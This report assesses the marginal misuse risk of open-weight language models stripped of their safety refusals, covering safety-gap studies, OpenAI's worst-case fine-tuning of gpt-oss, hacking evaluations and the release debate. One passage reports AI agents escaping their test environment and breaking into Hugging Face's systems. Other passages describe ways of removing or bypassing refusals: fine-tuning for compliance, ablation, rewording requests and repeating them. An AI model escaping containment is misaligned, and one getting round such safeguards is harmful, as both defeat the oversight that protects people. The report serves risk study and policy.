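A stripped model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what attackers can already get from other models, which can be much smaller than the effect of tampering. Suppose a model scores 0.04 on a scale of dangerous ability with its safeguards in place and 0.80 without them. Tampering raises its score by 0.76, but if another stripped model that scores 0.75 is already online, an attacker who switches to the new one gains only 0.05.

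### A model and its stripped version

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the effect of tampering, which they call the safety gap. They had a language model write 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and measured the share that each tested model answered. They multiplied this compliance rate by the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions.

The study covered Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The original Llama models usually complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. At a compliance rate of 95%, those accuracies would give scores of

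0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52

0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81

The difference in knowledge is probably larger than the difference in scores, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of the answers right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. Accuracies of 55% and 85% then correspond to knowing 40% and 80% of the answers, so the largest model would know about twice as many as the smallest.

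Nearly all the models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards in place, regardless of size. A developer who tested only the version it planned to release would see no sign that larger models were more dangerous to publish.

The result comes from only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training. The safety gap compares a model only with itself, so a model with a wide gap can still pose little marginal risk.

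### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to estimate marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In its model card, it asks whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

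For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version further to be as capable as possible at biology, with the help of web browsing, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They didn't release either version.

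Further training substantially improved the model's biology scores, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on all but one of the internal biology tests, where it led by one point. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model that could also browse the web.

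The hacking version hardly improved, because the released model had never refused the hacking tests and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

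OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model didn't reach High even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues gave the other open models no such training, so their comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. But a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out.

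Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it to one release after another. If each new model may exceed the best existing open model by up to 3 points, ten releases could raise the level by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

OpenAI's test was unusual for its time. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Z.AI has since said it finished its safety evaluations before publishing GLM-5.3. In their joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI recommend simulating tampering before release. They cite OpenAI's work as the example but include no results from such a test of GLM-5.3.

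### How far open models trail closed ones

The gpt-oss results describe one model in 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open models with earlier closed ones. The first three rows of the table come from that comparison, and the last comes from an assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

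| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closed model of similar ability | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking.

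The next leading open models narrowed the gap unevenly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine for running web code, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best US models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

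GLM-5.3 followed in August. By Z.AI's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months.

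These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker who can keep trying could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Where tampering adds little

People may have little need to strip open-weight models before using them for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the government results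 for other open models are consistent with this finding. Most of the added danger in hacking therefore comes from releasing a capable model at all. Making refusals survive ablation would change little unless the model first learned to refuse hacking requests.

Refusal matters more in biology. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, the unmodified gpt-oss scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the version without refusals scored above the human experts. Tampering added much less to what was already available than it did to gpt-oss's own score, because the other open models scored about the same once the researchers had got around their refusals.

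Attackers can also reword a request. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies how terrorists use technology, put harmful prompts to 27 models in 2026, 23 of them open-weight. When a prompt claimed to come from a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Two stripped models in the test complied with 89% and 100% of requests. For someone willing to reword a prompt, a stripped model therefore raises compliance from 42% to between 89% and 100%, and also provides certainty that nobody is watching.

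The same test compared the models' answers with the results of web searches that a competent person could have made. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Only two of the 27 were stripped models, so at least 13 of the 25 ordinary ones gave such an answer. This weakens the argument that models only repeat what a search engine would find, though one such answer doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through a whole attack.

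### Misuse on record

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models tagged as stripped, so they are easy to get, but download counts and tags don't record what people did with them.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help. They involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. This is evidence that attackers use AI, but the totals include both hosted and open models and don't show how many cases, if any, involved a stripped model. They also don't show that any attack would have failed without AI.

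The most clearly documented harm from openly released models is the non-consensual sexual images that Henderson and Lemley describe, which came from image generators. There is no comparable record of harm from language models that depended on someone removing their refusals.

Evidence of serious hacking with open models is also limited. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.AI published the weights. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls to ban open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

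Misuse of open models also leaves fewer traces than misuse of hosted ones. A company that hosts a model can see abuse and report it, as OpenAI has done with phishing campaigns, but nobody receives such records from a model running on a private computer. Public reports therefore tend to undercount cases involving open models, by an unknown amount. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but they caution against treating its absence as evidence of safety.

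Size still limits who can misuse the strongest models. At half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would fill more than six 80-gigabyte processors, while gpt-oss needs only one. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger from the largest open models. But if one such group offered a stripped model as an online service, people without the hardware could misuse it too.

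### What defenders gain from the same access

The methods that weaken refusal also help people study and repair it. Researchers discovered the refusal direction by reading and changing activations, which a chatbot's website doesn't allow. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* applies ablation to models that refuse harmless requests, so that they answer those requests but still decline harmful ones. A user who needs a model to discuss medication doses or analyse malware may have good reason to make this change.

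Open weights also help auditors, who can use full internal access to check a developer's claims about a model and test it with the tools a real attacker would use. AISI's Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights. Developers could instead give researchers access privately, but they would then choose who examines their models and could withdraw that access.

Security teams use open models for defence. In July 2026, agents running on closed OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

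However, defenders need time to use these advantages to fix flaws. A company may have to update thousands of machines, and one unpatched flaw is enough for an attacker to get in. Before comparable models became widely available, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is the best example of what a delay can achieve, although the vulnerabilities still had to be fixed.

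### The disagreement over release

Özcan and colleagues say developers should publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that nobody can recall the weights if the developer is wrong. Some leaders of closed-model companies share the concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open release, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3 appeared that open models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

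*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may not justify the level of alarm, citing Kimi K3's failure to execute arbitrary code using any of the 41 flaws. That was a fair reason for doubt in July, but GLM-5.3 has since come much closer to the leading closed models.

Supporters of open release put more weight on what society loses when a few companies control the strongest models. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. People can also run open models without sending private data to a company, adapt them to languages that large developers neglect, and keep using them after the developer loses interest. Giving access only to approved researchers would preserve few of these benefits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants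 the United States to develop more open models.

Both camps include companies with money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

Much of the practical dispute is about whether holding back one model achieves anything. If another developer will publish an equally capable model within a few months, one company's restraint delays access by only those months. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban by one developer or country, but a weaker one to a delay, because defenders can use the time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window for preparation, and the lag has been shrinking.

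Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.AI in 2026, support open release but propose treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and no company can supervise its use. They also consider how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable to release in one year and not in another.

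Their framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights in full because even stripped or maliciously fine-tuned versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. Open models that surpass the best closed models need the most intensive evaluation, while those well behind need lighter checks.

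The condition for the green zone is the right one for this threat because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. It is also demanding, because if a stripped model has to be acceptably safe, refusal training can't justify its release. The developer has to rely instead on the model's lack of dangerous ability or on society's defences.

Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the thresholds should be for open models. They recommend an overall judgment instead of separate tests for ability, likely attackers and society's defences. This lets developers consider circumstances that a fixed number would miss, but two developers could place the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staged release, while Anthropic's researchers describe it as released without meaningful safeguards.
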